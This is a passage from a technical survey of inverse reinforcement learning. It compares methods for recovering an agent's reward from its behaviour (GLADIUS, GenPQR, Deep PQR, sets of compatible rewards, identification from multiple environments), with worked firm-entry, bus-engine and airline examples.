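Repeated regression with neural networks can diverge even with unlimited data. Kang and colleagues avoid this problem by searching for a single Q function that minimises the sum of two penalties. The first is the negative log probability of the observed choices. The second is the squared gap between the two sides of the anchor's Bellman equation, counted only when the agent took the anchor action. The choices determine the differences between Q values in a state, and the anchor's equation determines their level.

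The second penalty is hard to compute because the equation averages over all possible next states, but the data contain only one next state per choice. Suppose the anchor action has a reward of zero and leads with equal probability to a state worth 8 or a state worth 12. With β = 0.9, its correct Q value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. An estimate from a single observed next state is either 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 or 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Both differ from the correct value by 1.8, so the squared gap averages 3.24 when it should be zero.

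This surplus is β² times the variance of the next state's value, and collecting more observations does not reduce it. A constant surplus would not affect the fit, but this one changes with the Q function being fitted, because V is computed from Q. A Q function that understates the differences in value between possible next states gets a smaller penalty, which biases the fit towards the wrong values.

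Kang and colleagues remove the surplus by estimating it. They train a second function ζ(s,a) to predict V(s'), and its average squared prediction error is the variance they need:

(Bellman gap)² = E[(gap from one observation)²] − β² min_ζ E[(V(s') − ζ)²]

The GLADIUS algorithm alternates between improving ζ with Q held fixed and improving Q with ζ held fixed. It then computes the reward as Q(s,a) − βζ(s,a), again without a model of the transitions. If the transitions are deterministic, the variance is zero and the correction disappears.

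They also prove that the algorithm converges to the true Q function on the states and actions in the data. Halving the error from limited data takes four times as many observations, and halving the error from limited training takes sixteen times as many steps. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true Q function and that its gradients satisfy a condition that very wide networks meet with high probability. The bus-engine experiments use networks with two hidden layers of ten units each, so the theorem may not cover them.

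### Classification followed by regressions

Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, go back to separate steps and simplify them. They start from the fact that log π is itself a compatible reward, and look for the shaping that turns it into the one that satisfies the anchor. Their method, GenPQR, first fits a classifier that predicts the agent's action from the state. It then solves

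q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + βE[q(s',anchor)|s,a]

by repeated regression, and the reward follows by subtraction:

r(s,a) = q(s,a) − q(s,anchor) + g(s)

When the firm's reward for being out is fixed at zero, q is −7.63 for staying out and −8.83 for entering, so the reward for entering is the difference, −1.2. For a firm already in the market, q is −8.32 for staying in and −9.12 for exiting, so the profit is 0.8. Both values match those from the anchor theorem. To fix a weighted average of rewards instead of one action's reward, the researcher replaces q(s,anchor) with the same weighted average of q.

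GenPQR's practical advantage over Deep PQR is that it uses more of the data. Deep PQR fits the anchor's value only to observations in which the agent takes the anchor action, whereas GenPQR fits q to every observation. If the agent takes the anchor action in one period out of six, Deep PQR's second step leaves out five sixths of the observations.

GenPQR still requires the agent to take the anchor action reasonably often, because its error bound grows with the largest value of 1/π(anchor|s). The bound also contains the factors 1/(1−β) and 1/p², where p is the smallest probability of any action. The firm's rarest action is exit, with probability 0.106, so 1/p² is about 89. In exchange, van der Laan and colleagues require the estimated policy to be accurate only on average over states, while Geng and colleagues require it to be accurate in every state and action.

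### Confidence intervals

None of these procedures gives a margin of error for its result. In their companion work on inference, van der Laan and colleagues provide one for summaries of the reward, but not for the reward in each state. A summary might be the value of following a fixed policy, the coefficient on market size in a line fitted through the recovered rewards, or the value an agent would achieve if it lost one of its options and chose again among the rest.

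Computing the summary directly from an estimated policy gives a biased answer, because flexible methods smooth over real differences between states. This bias can shrink more slowly than the sampling noise, which leaves an ordinary confidence interval centred in the wrong place. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore calculate how much the summary would change if each observed trajectory had slightly more weight. The average of these estimated changes is approximately the negative of the bias, so adding it to the first answer removes most of the bias. The remaining error behaves like an average over independent trajectories. It is approximately normal and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trajectories, so in large samples an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the corrected answer contains the target about 95% of the time.

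This result holds if every action has a probability safely above zero and the estimates of the policy and transitions improve fast enough. The interval is for the summary of the anchored reward, which can differ from the true value if the anchor is wrong. If a researcher wrongly fixes the firm's scrap value at zero, the interval for the operating profit narrows around 0.8 as the data grow, and with enough data it will exclude the true profit of 1. The interval measures only the uncertainty from limited data, so any doubt about the anchor is additional.

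### Tests on simulated agents

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the agent's reward, so they can measure the error in an estimate. They also know the anchor's reward, so the simulations show how well the methods work when the anchor is right, except for one test in which Geng and colleagues deliberately used a false anchor.

Geng and colleagues trained an agent with five actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a nonlinear reward function, and recorded 50,000 steps. The agent's state consisted of 5, 10, 20 or 40 numbers. They compared Deep PQR with three other methods: a maximum entropy method that treats Q as the reward, an adversarial method that assumes the reward depends only on the state, and a dynamic discrete choice method that assumes a linear reward. They shifted every estimate so that the anchor's reward was zero. They also gave the maximum entropy method the true Q value at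 one point, and the linear method the true Q and value functions.

Deep PQR recovered the reward most accurately and the maximum entropy method least accurately. Every method's error grew with the number of state variables. The linear method was less accurate than Deep PQR even though it had the true values, so the gap comes mostly from fitting a straight line to a curve. With too little training, Deep PQR's estimates of Q were poor because they add the outputs of several networks. The test provides little evidence about how well Deep PQR handles random transitions, which it is meant to handle, because each action moved the state by a fixed amount unless the move would have taken it out of bounds.

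Geng and colleagues also tested Deep PQR with wrong settings. When the agent's true discount factor was zero but Deep PQR was run with 0.9, the maximum entropy method did better, as expected for an agent that ignores the future. Deep PQR seemed more sensitive to the weight on entropy, and its error rose sharply when the true weight was 0.1 but it was set to 1. For an anchor with zero reward, Geng and colleagues suggest choosing the weight so that the average recovered reward matches a known average, such as a firm's average profit.

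In the same environment, van der Laan and colleagues compared GenPQR with Deep PQR over 100 repetitions, giving both methods the same estimated policy. The agent took the anchor action 16% of the time in the two smaller data sets and 25% in the largest.

| Trajectories | Observations of the anchor | Squared error, Deep PQR | Squared error, GenPQR | Correlation with true reward, Deep PQR | Correlation with true reward, GenPQR |
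|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 | 2.60 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 | 6,280 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

GenPQR's advantage over Deep PQR is large when observations of the anchor are scarce and small when they are plentiful, which fits the explanation that Deep PQR wastes data. GenPQR also ran about 30% faster. But even in the best case, the estimates' correlation with the true reward is 0.73, so they account for only about half of its variation. The estimates from 2,500 trajectories fell short of the theorem's exact recovery even though the anchor and the choice model were both correct.

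Kang and colleagues report much smaller errors on a simpler problem, a simulated version of Zurcher's buses. Maintenance costs 1 per unit of mileage, a new engine costs 5, and the discount factor is 0.95. Each month without a replacement adds between one and four units of mileage, up to a total of 20. They recorded each bus for 100 periods and measured the average percentage error of the recovered rewards over the states and actions in the data.

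| Buses | GLADIUS | Rust's method | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.4% | 3.6% | 4.9% | 114% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 113% | 72% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | ran out of memory | 119% | 46% |

GLADIUS surprisingly beat Rust's method, even though Rust's method had the correct linear formula and the exact transition probabilities. Kang and colleagues point out that most observations come from buses with low mileage, where GLADIUS is very accurate. The anchor probably matters too. With 50 buses, GLADIUS's estimate of the replacement cost is within 0.002 of the true value at every mileage from 1 to 10, as one would expect if the researchers had supplied that cost as the anchor. Rust's method had to estimate it and got 4.81. For the maintenance decisions among the listed 50-bus estimates, the average error is about 6% for GLADIUS and 3.5% for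 Rust's method. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS is more accurate on maintenance as well.

GLADIUS does worst at mileages that buses rarely reach. With 50 buses, it estimates the maintenance cost at a mileage of 10 as 13.7, but the true cost is 10. Rust's method gives 9.7 because it uses a correct formula for the cost, which also holds at mileages with no data. The headline percentages understate this error because they weight each mileage by how often it occurs. The error would matter to a company that wanted to know what happens if it keeps its engines longer.

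Kang and colleagues also added irrelevant variables to the state without telling the algorithm which were irrelevant. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS's error rose from 1.2% with two extra variables to 11% with a hundred. SAmQ, which groups similar states before estimating, had an error of 1.8% with two extra variables and could not run with twenty. This shows that GLADIUS can handle many irrelevant variables, but a reward that depended on a hundred variables would be a harder test.

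Behavioural cloning gets the rewards badly wrong because it only fits the agent's choices, which don't determine the level of Q in each state. It still copies behaviour well. Kang and colleagues used it to imitate experts in three standard control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft, with between 1 and 15 demonstrations. Its average score matched or beat that of GLADIUS in 13 of 15 comparisons.

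### The airline study

With real agents there is no true reward to compare against, so Geng and colleagues tested their estimates by how well they predicted behaviour. They studied 11 airlines and the 1,770 pairs of 60 large American metropolitan areas. The state included the distance between the cities, their populations, the number of passengers, the airline's existing flights and the number of competitors flying non-stop. They set the discount factor at 0.95, the weight on entropy at 1 and the reward for staying out at zero. They estimated the rewards from 2013 and 2014 data and tested the predictions on data from January 2015.

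Deep PQR predicted the January decisions better than the method with linear rewards. This supports the more flexible model of behaviour, but it can't support the anchor, because every compatible reward would get the same score on these data. That includes rewards in which staying out of a market is worth something to an airline, perhaps because it can use the aircraft elsewhere.

Geng and colleagues also checked whether the rewards looked plausible. American Airlines' five most rewarding markets all involved Dallas, its largest hub, and a hub makes connecting routes cheaper to enter. This is reassuring about the method as a whole but weak evidence for the particular numbers, because any sensible method would presumably find that American favours Dallas, and other compatible rewards could give the same top five.

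They then asked what would happen if the number of non-stop competitors in each market rose from 5 to 9. Most airlines became less likely to enter, especially the smaller ones, which agrees with earlier research on the industry. American became more likely to enter, which, taken literally, means that competition attracts it.

Geng and colleagues think that something missing from the data is responsible. For example, unusually strong demand in a market would attract both American and its rivals, making American appear to follow its rivals. They suggest combining Deep PQR with an instrumental variable, which affects whether American enters only by changing the number of competitors.

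A better anchor would not have prevented this result, because the error arose in the first step of Deep PQR, which estimates the policy before the anchor is used. When only the number of competitors in the current state changes, the predicted chance of entry comes directly from the estimated policy at that state, and that policy is the same under every compatible reward. The January test did not reveal the error because American presumably kept flying where its rivals flew. The error became visible only when Geng and colleagues changed the number of competitors and held everything else fixed.

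## The case for reporting every compatible reward

Because behaviour provides no evidence for an anchored reward over the other compatible ones, some researchers argue that a study should report the compatible set and claim nothing more. Anyone who needs a single reward can then choose one from the set if they can justify the choice.

*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) studies the whole set of compatible rewards. Earlier algorithms used a built-in rule to select one reward. A maximum-margin algorithm, for example, selects the reward under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the most. Such a rule is a normalisation, because nothing in the observed behaviour shows that agents' rewards follow it.

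Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) explain in *Reward Compatibility* that the observer doesn't know why the expert (the field's word for the observed agent) behaves as it does. But if the model of behaviour is right, the expert's goal is somewhere in the set of compatible rewards, and the demonstrations give no reason to prefer one member of the set to another.

Researchers who report every compatible reward can still choose one later. Metelli and colleagues say that they ultimately want just one reward from the set, but they study all of it so that their results don't depend on the selection rule. Studying the full set also shows how the rule affects the result. If two algorithms report different entry costs from the same complete record, and both costs fit, the difference comes from the algorithms.

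### The compatible set of an agent that always acts optimally

Most of this work assumes that the agent always takes a best action, with no taste shocks and no bonus for randomising. Let V(s) be the expected discounted total from following the observed policy from state s, and let Q(s,a) be the total from taking action a once and following the policy afterwards. Metelli and colleagues restate the conditions that Ng and Russell gave in 2000. A reward is compatible if and only if, in every state,

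Q(s,a) = V(s) for each action the agent takes, and

Q(s,a) ≤ V(s) for each action it never takes.

These conditions cover only single departures from the policy, which is enough because if no single departure raises the expected return in any state, no series of departures does either. When the policy and transition probabilities are known, Q and V are weighted sums of the rewards, so the conditions are linear in the rewards. Linear programming can therefore find rewards that satisfy them.

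The conditions test a proposed reward but do not show what the compatible rewards look like. Metelli and colleagues derive an explicit formula. Define ζ(s,a) = V(s) − Q(s,a), which is the loss from taking action a once. The conditions make ζ zero for the actions the agent takes and at least zero for the others. Since Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + βE[V(s')|s,a], replacing Q with V − ζ and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = −ζ(s,a) + V(s) − βE[V(s')|s,a]

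The last two terms are the shaping term, with V as the potential. The first is a penalty on actions the agent doesn't take.

Conversely, the formula gives a compatible reward for any choice of a number V(s) for each state and a non-negative penalty for each untaken action. The actions the agent takes have zero penalty, so for them r(s,a) + βE[V(s')|s,a] equals V(s). This makes V the value of following the observed policy. Every other action falls short of V(s) by its penalty, so the agent can't gain by deviating from the policy.

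The firm without taste shocks from the earlier example enters as soon as it can and never leaves. Here u stands for V(Out) and v for V(In), with β = 0.9 as before.

| State | Action | Does the firm take it? | Compatible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | stay out | no | 0.1u − ζ₁ |
| Out | enter | yes | u − 0.9v |
| In | stay in | yes | 0.1v |
| In | exit | no | v − 0.9u − ζ₂ |

The true rewards of 0, −3, 1 and 2 correspond to u = 6, v = 10, ζ₁ = 0.6 and ζ₂ = 2.6. Even if an observer knew the first three rewards, the scrap value could be anything up to 4.6, because a firm that never sells its equipment shows only that selling isn't worth it. With softmax choices, the same three rewards would fix the scrap value at exactly 2.

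### The all-zero reward

Setting every V and every ζ to zero makes every reward zero. This all-zero reward is in the compatible set whatever an optimal agent does, because no other behaviour would earn more.

Metelli and colleagues note that requiring a strictly positive penalty on every untaken action makes the observed policy the only optimal one. This excludes the all-zero reward but still allows rewards that are hardly more informative. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, point out that a reward of 0 for whatever the expert does and −1 for anything else always fits. This reward penalises the firm for not entering the market but doesn't explain why it enters.

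The softmax agent's compatible set doesn't usually contain the all-zero reward. If every reward were zero, a softmax firm would enter half the time and stay half the time, but the observed probabilities are 0.534 and 0.894. The set does contain log π, which does little more than restate the behaviour.

The set of compatible rewards is also larger for an optimal agent than for a softmax agent. An optimal agent that takes one action in each state leaves one free value per state and one free penalty per untaken action. With a thousand states and five actions in each, that makes 1,000 values and 4,000 penalties, as many free numbers as there are rewards. The penalties can't be negative, so the data exclude some reward functions, but they don't determine any combination of rewards exactly. A softmax agent leaves only the 1,000 values free.

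The set of rewards compatible with an optimal agent's behaviour therefore includes some that shaping alone can't produce. For example, any compatible reward multiplied by a positive number still fits the optimal agent's behaviour, whereas doubling a softmax agent's rewards and changing nothing else would make its choices more consistent.

### What different kinds of data can separate

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues gave a general account that covers choices and other kinds of data. They put two rewards in the same class if both would produce the same data from a given source, so no amount of data from that source can separate them. With softmax choices and known transition probabilities, a class consists of one reward and all its shaped versions.

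When an agent chooses optimally, which rewards an observer can tell apart depends on how the agent handles ties. If it sometimes takes each of its equally good actions, it would try every action under the all-zero reward, and an observer could tell that reward from the firm's. Metelli and colleagues allow the agent to stick to one of several equally good actions, so the all-zero reward fits every record of behaviour.

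Using a reward, for example to predict an entry rate, means calculating something from it. A data source is sufficient for that use if the calculation gives the same answer for every reward compatible with the data.

Comparisons of whole histories are another possible source of information. Suppose the firm's owner looks at two histories and says which is better, choosing each with probability proportional to the exponential of its discounted total reward. These answers reveal differences between totals, just as softmax choices reveal differences between Q values.

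When the firm's scrap value is 2 + c and its entry cost is 4 + c, its choices can't reveal c. If both histories start outside the market, the owner's comparison can't reveal c either, because the extra c paid on entry and the extra c received on exit cancel over each history.

Now suppose that in one history the firm starts outside and stays out, while in the other it starts inside, sells up at once and stays out afterwards. The totals are 0 and 2 + c. The owner prefers the second history with probability 0.88 if c is 0, 0.5 if c is −2, and 0.12 if c is −4. We can therefore infer c from the owner's answers, which we could not do from any record of entry and exit.

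These comparisons still leave one number unknown, while softmax choices leave two. Adding the same amount to every reward raises the total of every endless history equally, so the owner's answers don't change.

| Use | Optimal choices | Softmax choices | Comparisons between different starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict what an optimal firm does if nothing changes | enough | enough | enough |
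| Predict how a flat grant changes a softmax firm's entry rate | not enough | enough | enough |
| Predict how a refund of a quarter of the entry cost changes that rate | not enough | not enough | enough |
| State the operating profit in absolute terms | not enough | not enough | not enough |

The table assumes that the owner judges histories by the same reward that drives the firm, and that the observer knows how noisy the answers are.

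*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends this account by letting the reward depend on the next state as well as the present state and action. This adds another ambiguity. Suppose a firm that enters has an equal chance of getting a good site or a bad one. Entry might cost 4 at either site, or 2 at the good one and 6 at the bad one. The average is 4 in both cases, so the firm makes the same choices. An owner's comparisons of histories with different sites could reveal the difference.

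### How much data the set requires

So far the observer has known the policy and the transition probabilities exactly. With finite data, the observer can only estimate the set of compatible rewards and needs a way to measure the error. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the Hausdorff distance between the estimated set and the true one. The gap between two rewards is their largest difference for any action in any state. Each reward in either set has a gap to the closest reward in the other set, and the Hausdorff distance is the largest of these gaps. If gaps were measured only from the true set, an algorithm that returned every possible reward would have zero error, even though it ruled none out.

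Their agent acts for H periods rather than indefinitely, its rewards lie between −1 and 1, and its policy is known. The researcher can put the system in any state, try any action and see what happens next. Let X be the number of states, A the number of actions, ε the acceptable error and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. In the hardest problems, the number of trials must grow at least in proportion to

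(H³XA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + X)

Trying every action in every state equally often achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. When there are many states, doubling their number roughly quadruples the data needed. Doubling the number of actions doubles the data needed, and halving the error quadruples it. Doubling the horizon multiplies it by eight, or by four if the transition probabilities are the same in every period.

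The researcher has to try actions the expert never takes. In one hard problem in the proof, the expert's action leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability, and one of the other actions leads to the good state slightly more often. A compatible reward has to offset that advantage, so the researcher must find out which action has it. The second factor of X arises because an action may lead to many states. The researcher has to estimate the probability of each one accurately, since some compatible reward will put a high value on any state whose probability is wrong.

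The upper and lower bounds have matching rates, but their values are far apart. With 100 states, 5 actions, 20 periods, an error of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, the lower bound is about 9 million trials and the upper bound is about 4 trillion. The theory is therefore good for comparing problems but of little help in deciding how much data to collect for a particular one.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli also show that small errors in the transition probabilities cause only small errors in the set, as long as rewards are free to vary within their bounds. Some common restrictions make the set smaller but break this guarantee, which can make the set much harder to estimate. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the expert chooses between two actions. The expert's action leads to the good state with probability 0.501, and the other action leads there with probability 0.5. The compatible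 rewards are those that are at least as high in the good state as in the bad one. If the researcher estimates 0.499 instead of 0.501, the estimated set contains the rewards that are at least as high in the bad state as in the good one. Without the restriction, the reward could also depend on the action, and a tiny difference between the rewards of the two actions would offset the error.

Komanduru and Honorio's earlier *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concerns a single reward instead of the set. It gives a minimum number of samples that grows as n log n, where n is the number of states. This is much slower growth than for the set, but the two results are not directly comparable. As Metelli and colleagues point out, the earlier one counts whole trajectories, allows only two actions and involves picking the right reward from a finite list.

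### Records that show only the expert

Researchers usually can't try every action in every state. They have a fixed record of the expert's behaviour, and if the expert is deterministic, the record shows only what follows from the expert's own actions. The full set of compatible rewards depends on where the other actions lead, so even an endless record of this kind may not determine it.

*Offline Inverse RL*, by Lazzati and colleagues, proposes reporting two sets of rewards that the data can determine. The guaranteed set contains the rewards that are compatible for every value the unobserved transition probabilities could take, and the possible set contains those that are compatible for at least one value. The true compatible set always includes the guaranteed set and is always included in the possible set.

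When the data cover only the expert's behaviour, the guaranteed set is close to trivial. Lazzati and colleagues prove that every reward in it is at least as high for the expert's action as for any other action in the same state. The data don't include the outcomes of untried actions, so an untried action might lead to the same next states as the expert's action. The future would then be the same either way, and the expert's action could be optimal only if its immediate reward were at least as high.

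This excludes every investment. The optimal firm pays 3 to enter, when it could stay out for 0, because entering leads to years of profit. Its record never shows what happens to a firm that stays out, so a researcher with only that record can't rule out that such a firm ends up in the market anyway. Paying to enter would then be a mistake, so the guaranteed set leaves out the true reward. From the rewards that remain, the researcher learns little more than that the expert likes what it does, which Lazzati and colleagues describe as close to behavioural cloning.

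The remedy is to learn which states the other actions lead to. Lazzati and colleagues prove that once the transition probabilities of an untaken action are known and differ from those of the expert's action, the guaranteed set includes reward functions that give the untaken action a higher reward. A second record from a less consistent agent can supply these probabilities. In the firm's case, common sense is enough, because a firm that stays out of a market is still out of it the next period.

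The PIRLO algorithm accounts for limited data by considering every transition model close to the estimated one. With high probability, its guaranteed set contains only compatible rewards and its possible set contains all of them. A researcher can test a candidate reward and learn that it is compatible, that it isn't, or that the data are insufficient to tell. This approach requires more data, and the amount required includes a term that grows as the sixth power of the horizon.

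### Grading rewards by how well they fit

The compatible set is also hard to estimate when there are many states. Researchers often assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a finite list of known features, which makes ordinary reinforcement learning feasible even with infinitely many states. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that even under this assumption, the number of observations of the expert needed to estimate the compatible set must grow in proportion to the number of states. This dependence disappears if the researcher already knows the expert's policy, so the difficulty lies in learning what the expert does in each state.

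The linear assumption can also make the set too small. If no linear boundary separates the features of the expert's actions from those of the other actions in any period, the only compatible linear reward is zero everywhere. The expert may still have a sensible reward that isn't linear in the features.

Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a grade. Let J*(r) be the highest expected total that any policy could achieve under reward r, and let J^π(r) be the expected total of the observed policy. The grade is

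C(r) = J*(r) − J^π(r)

The shortfall of a reward r measures how far the observed behaviour falls below the best behaviour under r. A compatible reward has a shortfall of zero, and a small shortfall means the reward nearly fits.

They illustrate this with a person who chooses between a muffin, a cake and a bad vegetable soup. The true rewards are 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup, so the person always takes the muffin.

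| Candidate reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Muffin and cake swapped | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Soup best, the others equally bad | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Soup best, muffin close behind | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The yes-or-no test rejects all three false candidates, while the grade treats swapping the muffin and the cake as a much smaller error than preferring soup to both. But the last candidate gets the same grade as the swapped one, even though it has the person loving soup and hating cake. The person's choices show only that the muffin is nearly the best option under both candidates, not how the other options compare. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that grading can't identify the true reward any better than the compatible set can.

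The all-zero reward has a shortfall of zero, so it gets a perfect grade. The grade also depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing the third candidate's rewards by 1,000 cuts its shortfall from 2 to 0.002 without correcting its preferences, so a fair comparison needs candidates on a common scale.

The grade does improve the computation, because nobody has to list a set with infinitely many members. The CATY-IRL algorithm first explores the environment, then takes one candidate reward at a time. It estimates J^π(r) from the demonstrations and J*(r) from the exploration, and accepts the candidate if the difference is below a chosen threshold. With linear features, the amount of data needed depends on the feature dimension d and the horizon but not on the number of states.

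In a problem with a finite number of states, grading every possible reward requires exploration that grows with the square of that number. For a handful of candidates, the exploration grows only in proportion to the number of states, which helps researchers who start with a few serious hypotheses about what the agent wants. These guarantees are theoretical, and Lazzati and colleagues left experiments with the algorithm to others.

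In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues extend the method to fixed records and to experts who make mistakes. If the researcher knows that the expert's shortfall lies between L and U, the compatible rewards are those under which the shortfall is in that range. When L is above zero, this excludes the all-zero reward, under which no behaviour can fall short. L is hard to know because it requires evidence about the expert's mistakes, measured in the units of the expert's unknown reward.

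### Whether the set is too large to use

A set this large can still guide some decisions, because many uses need only what its members have in common, as in the table of government schemes. The set may contain the all-zero reward, and for an optimal agent it has as many free numbers as there are rewards. How much the members have in common depends heavily on the agent.

Suppose the government offers the optimal firm a grant of 1 each time it enters. Under every compatible reward, a firm outside the market still enters at once, so the set gives a definite prediction. For a firm already in the market, the prediction depends on which compatible reward is used. With the true scrap value of 2, the firm stays. But a scrap value of 4.1 fits the original record just as well, and with that value the firm would exit and re-enter to collect the grant, because exit would be worth at least 4.1 + 0.9 ×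 7 = 10.4, compared with 10 for staying.

The disagreement is still useful to the government. If the other three rewards are right, the firm starts to leave and re-enter only when the scrap value is above 3.7, so the government can ask a dealer whether the equipment would fetch more than that and does not need its exact price. If the government had instead used an anchor that set the scrap value to zero, it would have predicted that the firm stays, without any sign that the prediction depended on the anchor.

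The reply is weaker when the members disagree about most things. Metelli and colleagues faced this problem when they wanted to reuse a recovered reward in an environment with different transition probabilities. Their guarantee assumes that every reward compatible with the observed behaviour is also compatible with what the expert would do in the new environment. They consider this assumption unavoidable when the only evidence is an optimal expert in one environment, because its choices don't show how much worse the other actions are. In effect, the members must agree about the new environment, and the firm's example shows that they can easily disagree.

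Some uses do require a single reward. An engineer who wants to train a controller has to give it one, or else choose a policy by its worst result over the set. Metelli and colleagues' 2023 results guarantee that, for each compatible reward, an accurate estimated set contains a reward whose optimal policies do nearly as well. But they don't identify that reward, and they leave open how the guarantee applies to a reward picked by a particular rule.

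The choice may not matter much if the engineer only wants to copy the expert. Skalse and Abate note that the inferred reward then only has to help the imitation, not match the demonstrator's true intentions. It does have to match them when the aim is to understand what someone wants, so a reward picked from the set for convenience could be badly misleading.

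## The case for adding data or structure that narrows the set

A researcher who needs one reward but can't justify an anchor action can look for information that distinguishes between the compatible rewards. This might be new data, such as the same agent's choices in a second environment, or outside evidence, such as asset prices. The researcher can also restrict the form of the reward or impose a weak restriction, such as that a scrap value is not negative.

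Cao and colleagues separate the immediate reward from the value of later states by keeping the reward fixed and changing either where the actions lead or how heavily the agent discounts the future.

### Why two environments can be enough

Suppose an agent has the same reward r in two environments, and a candidate reward r̂ explains its softmax choices in both. In the first environment, r̂ must be a shaped version of r:

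r̂(s,a) − r(s,a) = Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s')|s,a]

The second environment has a different discount factor β₂, different transition probabilities, or both. It allows its own potential Φ₂, and E₂ averages over its next states:

r̂(s,a) − r(s,a) = Φ₂(s) − β₂E₂[Φ₂(s')|s,a]

The left-hand sides are the same, so the right-hand sides must be equal for every state and action. With A actions and X states, this gives AX equations for the 2X unknown values of Φ and Φ₂. With five actions and a thousand states, there are 5,000 equations and 2,000 unknowns.

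Constant potentials always solve these equations. If Φ equals k in every state and Φ₂ equals k(1−β)/(1−β₂), both sides equal (1−β)k. If there are no other solutions, r̂ differs from r only by a constant. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments therefore determine the reward up to a constant, but adding more environments of this kind cannot determine the constant itself.

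The firm example shows how a second discount factor narrows the set. Suppose two groups of firms earn the same rewards but have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8. Let the first group's potentials be Φ(Out) = d and Φ(In) = c, and call the second group's Φ₂. The rewards for staying out and staying in match only if 0.1d = 0.2Φ₂(Out) and 0.1c = 0.2Φ₂(In), so the second group's potentials are half as large. The reward for entering then matches only if d − 0.9c = 0.5d − 0.4c. This gives c = d, so the rewards are determined up to an added constant.

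### A market where half the entrants fail

Suppose the discount factor stays at 0.9 and the firm also operates in a second market. A firm that enters there pays the same cost and earns the same first-period profit, but has only a 50% chance of being in the market the next period. Otherwise it is out again, with nothing to sell.

Matching the rewards for staying out and staying in makes Φ and Φ₂ equal. Matching the reward for entering then requires

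d − 0.9c = d − 0.9(0.5c + 0.5d)

which again gives c = d. In the second market, half the entrants lose the deposit that c represents, so its size affects their decision.

The table compares the true reward with the reward recovered by wrongly setting the scrap value to zero. Both fit the first market perfectly, but they predict different behaviour in the second.

| Reward | Enters, first market | Stays, first market | Enters, second market | Stays, second market |
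|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, scrap value 2 | 0.534 | 0.894 | 0.373 | 0.981 |
| Scrap value set to 0 | 0.534 | 0.894 | 0.462 | 0.948 |

A researcher who sees both markets can calculate the reward directly. Let e be the reward for entering minus the reward for staying out, and m the reward for staying in minus the reward for exiting. Let D and D₂ be V(In) − V(Out) in the first and second markets. The log ratios of the choice probabilities give four equations:

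0.136 = e + 0.9D

2.136 = m + 0.9D

−0.518 = e + 0.45D₂

3.964 = m + 0.9D₂

The solution is e = −3, m = −1, D = 3.48 and D₂ = 5.52. The operating profit relative to staying out is 0.1D + log 0.894 − log 0.466 = 1. If staying out earns nothing, the scrap value is 2 and the entry cost is 4. Setting that one reward to zero fixes the constant, whereas the anchor theorem required a known reward in every state.

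### The rank condition, and choosing where to look

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) gives a condition that a researcher can check before using data from two experts. For each environment, the researcher records how raising each state's potential by one changes the reward of every action, which gives X columns of numbers, one per state. If the experts share a reward and a discount factor, their behaviour determines that reward up to a constant exactly when the 2X columns, placed side by side, have rank 2X − 1. The rank is the number of columns left after removing any that are combinations of the others. It can't reach 2X because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour in either environment. The firm's two markets give four columns with a rank of 3, so they meet the condition.

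If two environments fail the test, a third may rule out the remaining incorrect rewards. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) proposed that the researcher choose the environments. They distinguish representational ambiguity, which no experiment can remove, from experimental ambiguity, which the right choice of environments removes. If the agent always acts optimally and its reward depends only on the state, the representational ambiguity is limited to the reward's scale and an added constant.

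Their idea also works for the optimal firm, whose behaviour in one market revealed very little. Suppose the researcher can vary the chance p that an entrant succeeds, and the firm stops trying to enter when p falls below 1/3. At p = 1/3, the cost of an attempt equals its expected benefit, which is 0.9 × 1/3 × 10 = 3 times the operating profit per period. The researcher therefore learns the ratio of the entry cost to the profit, but not the dollar value of either.

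Amin, Jiang and Singh developed the approach further in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They point out that earlier work with several environments aimed to copy behaviour in those environments, while they aimed to generalise to new tasks.

Demonstrations are often expensive, so the order of the experiments matters. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a robotics laboratory that can easily change the weight or friction of an object but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. Their algorithm first tries every available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

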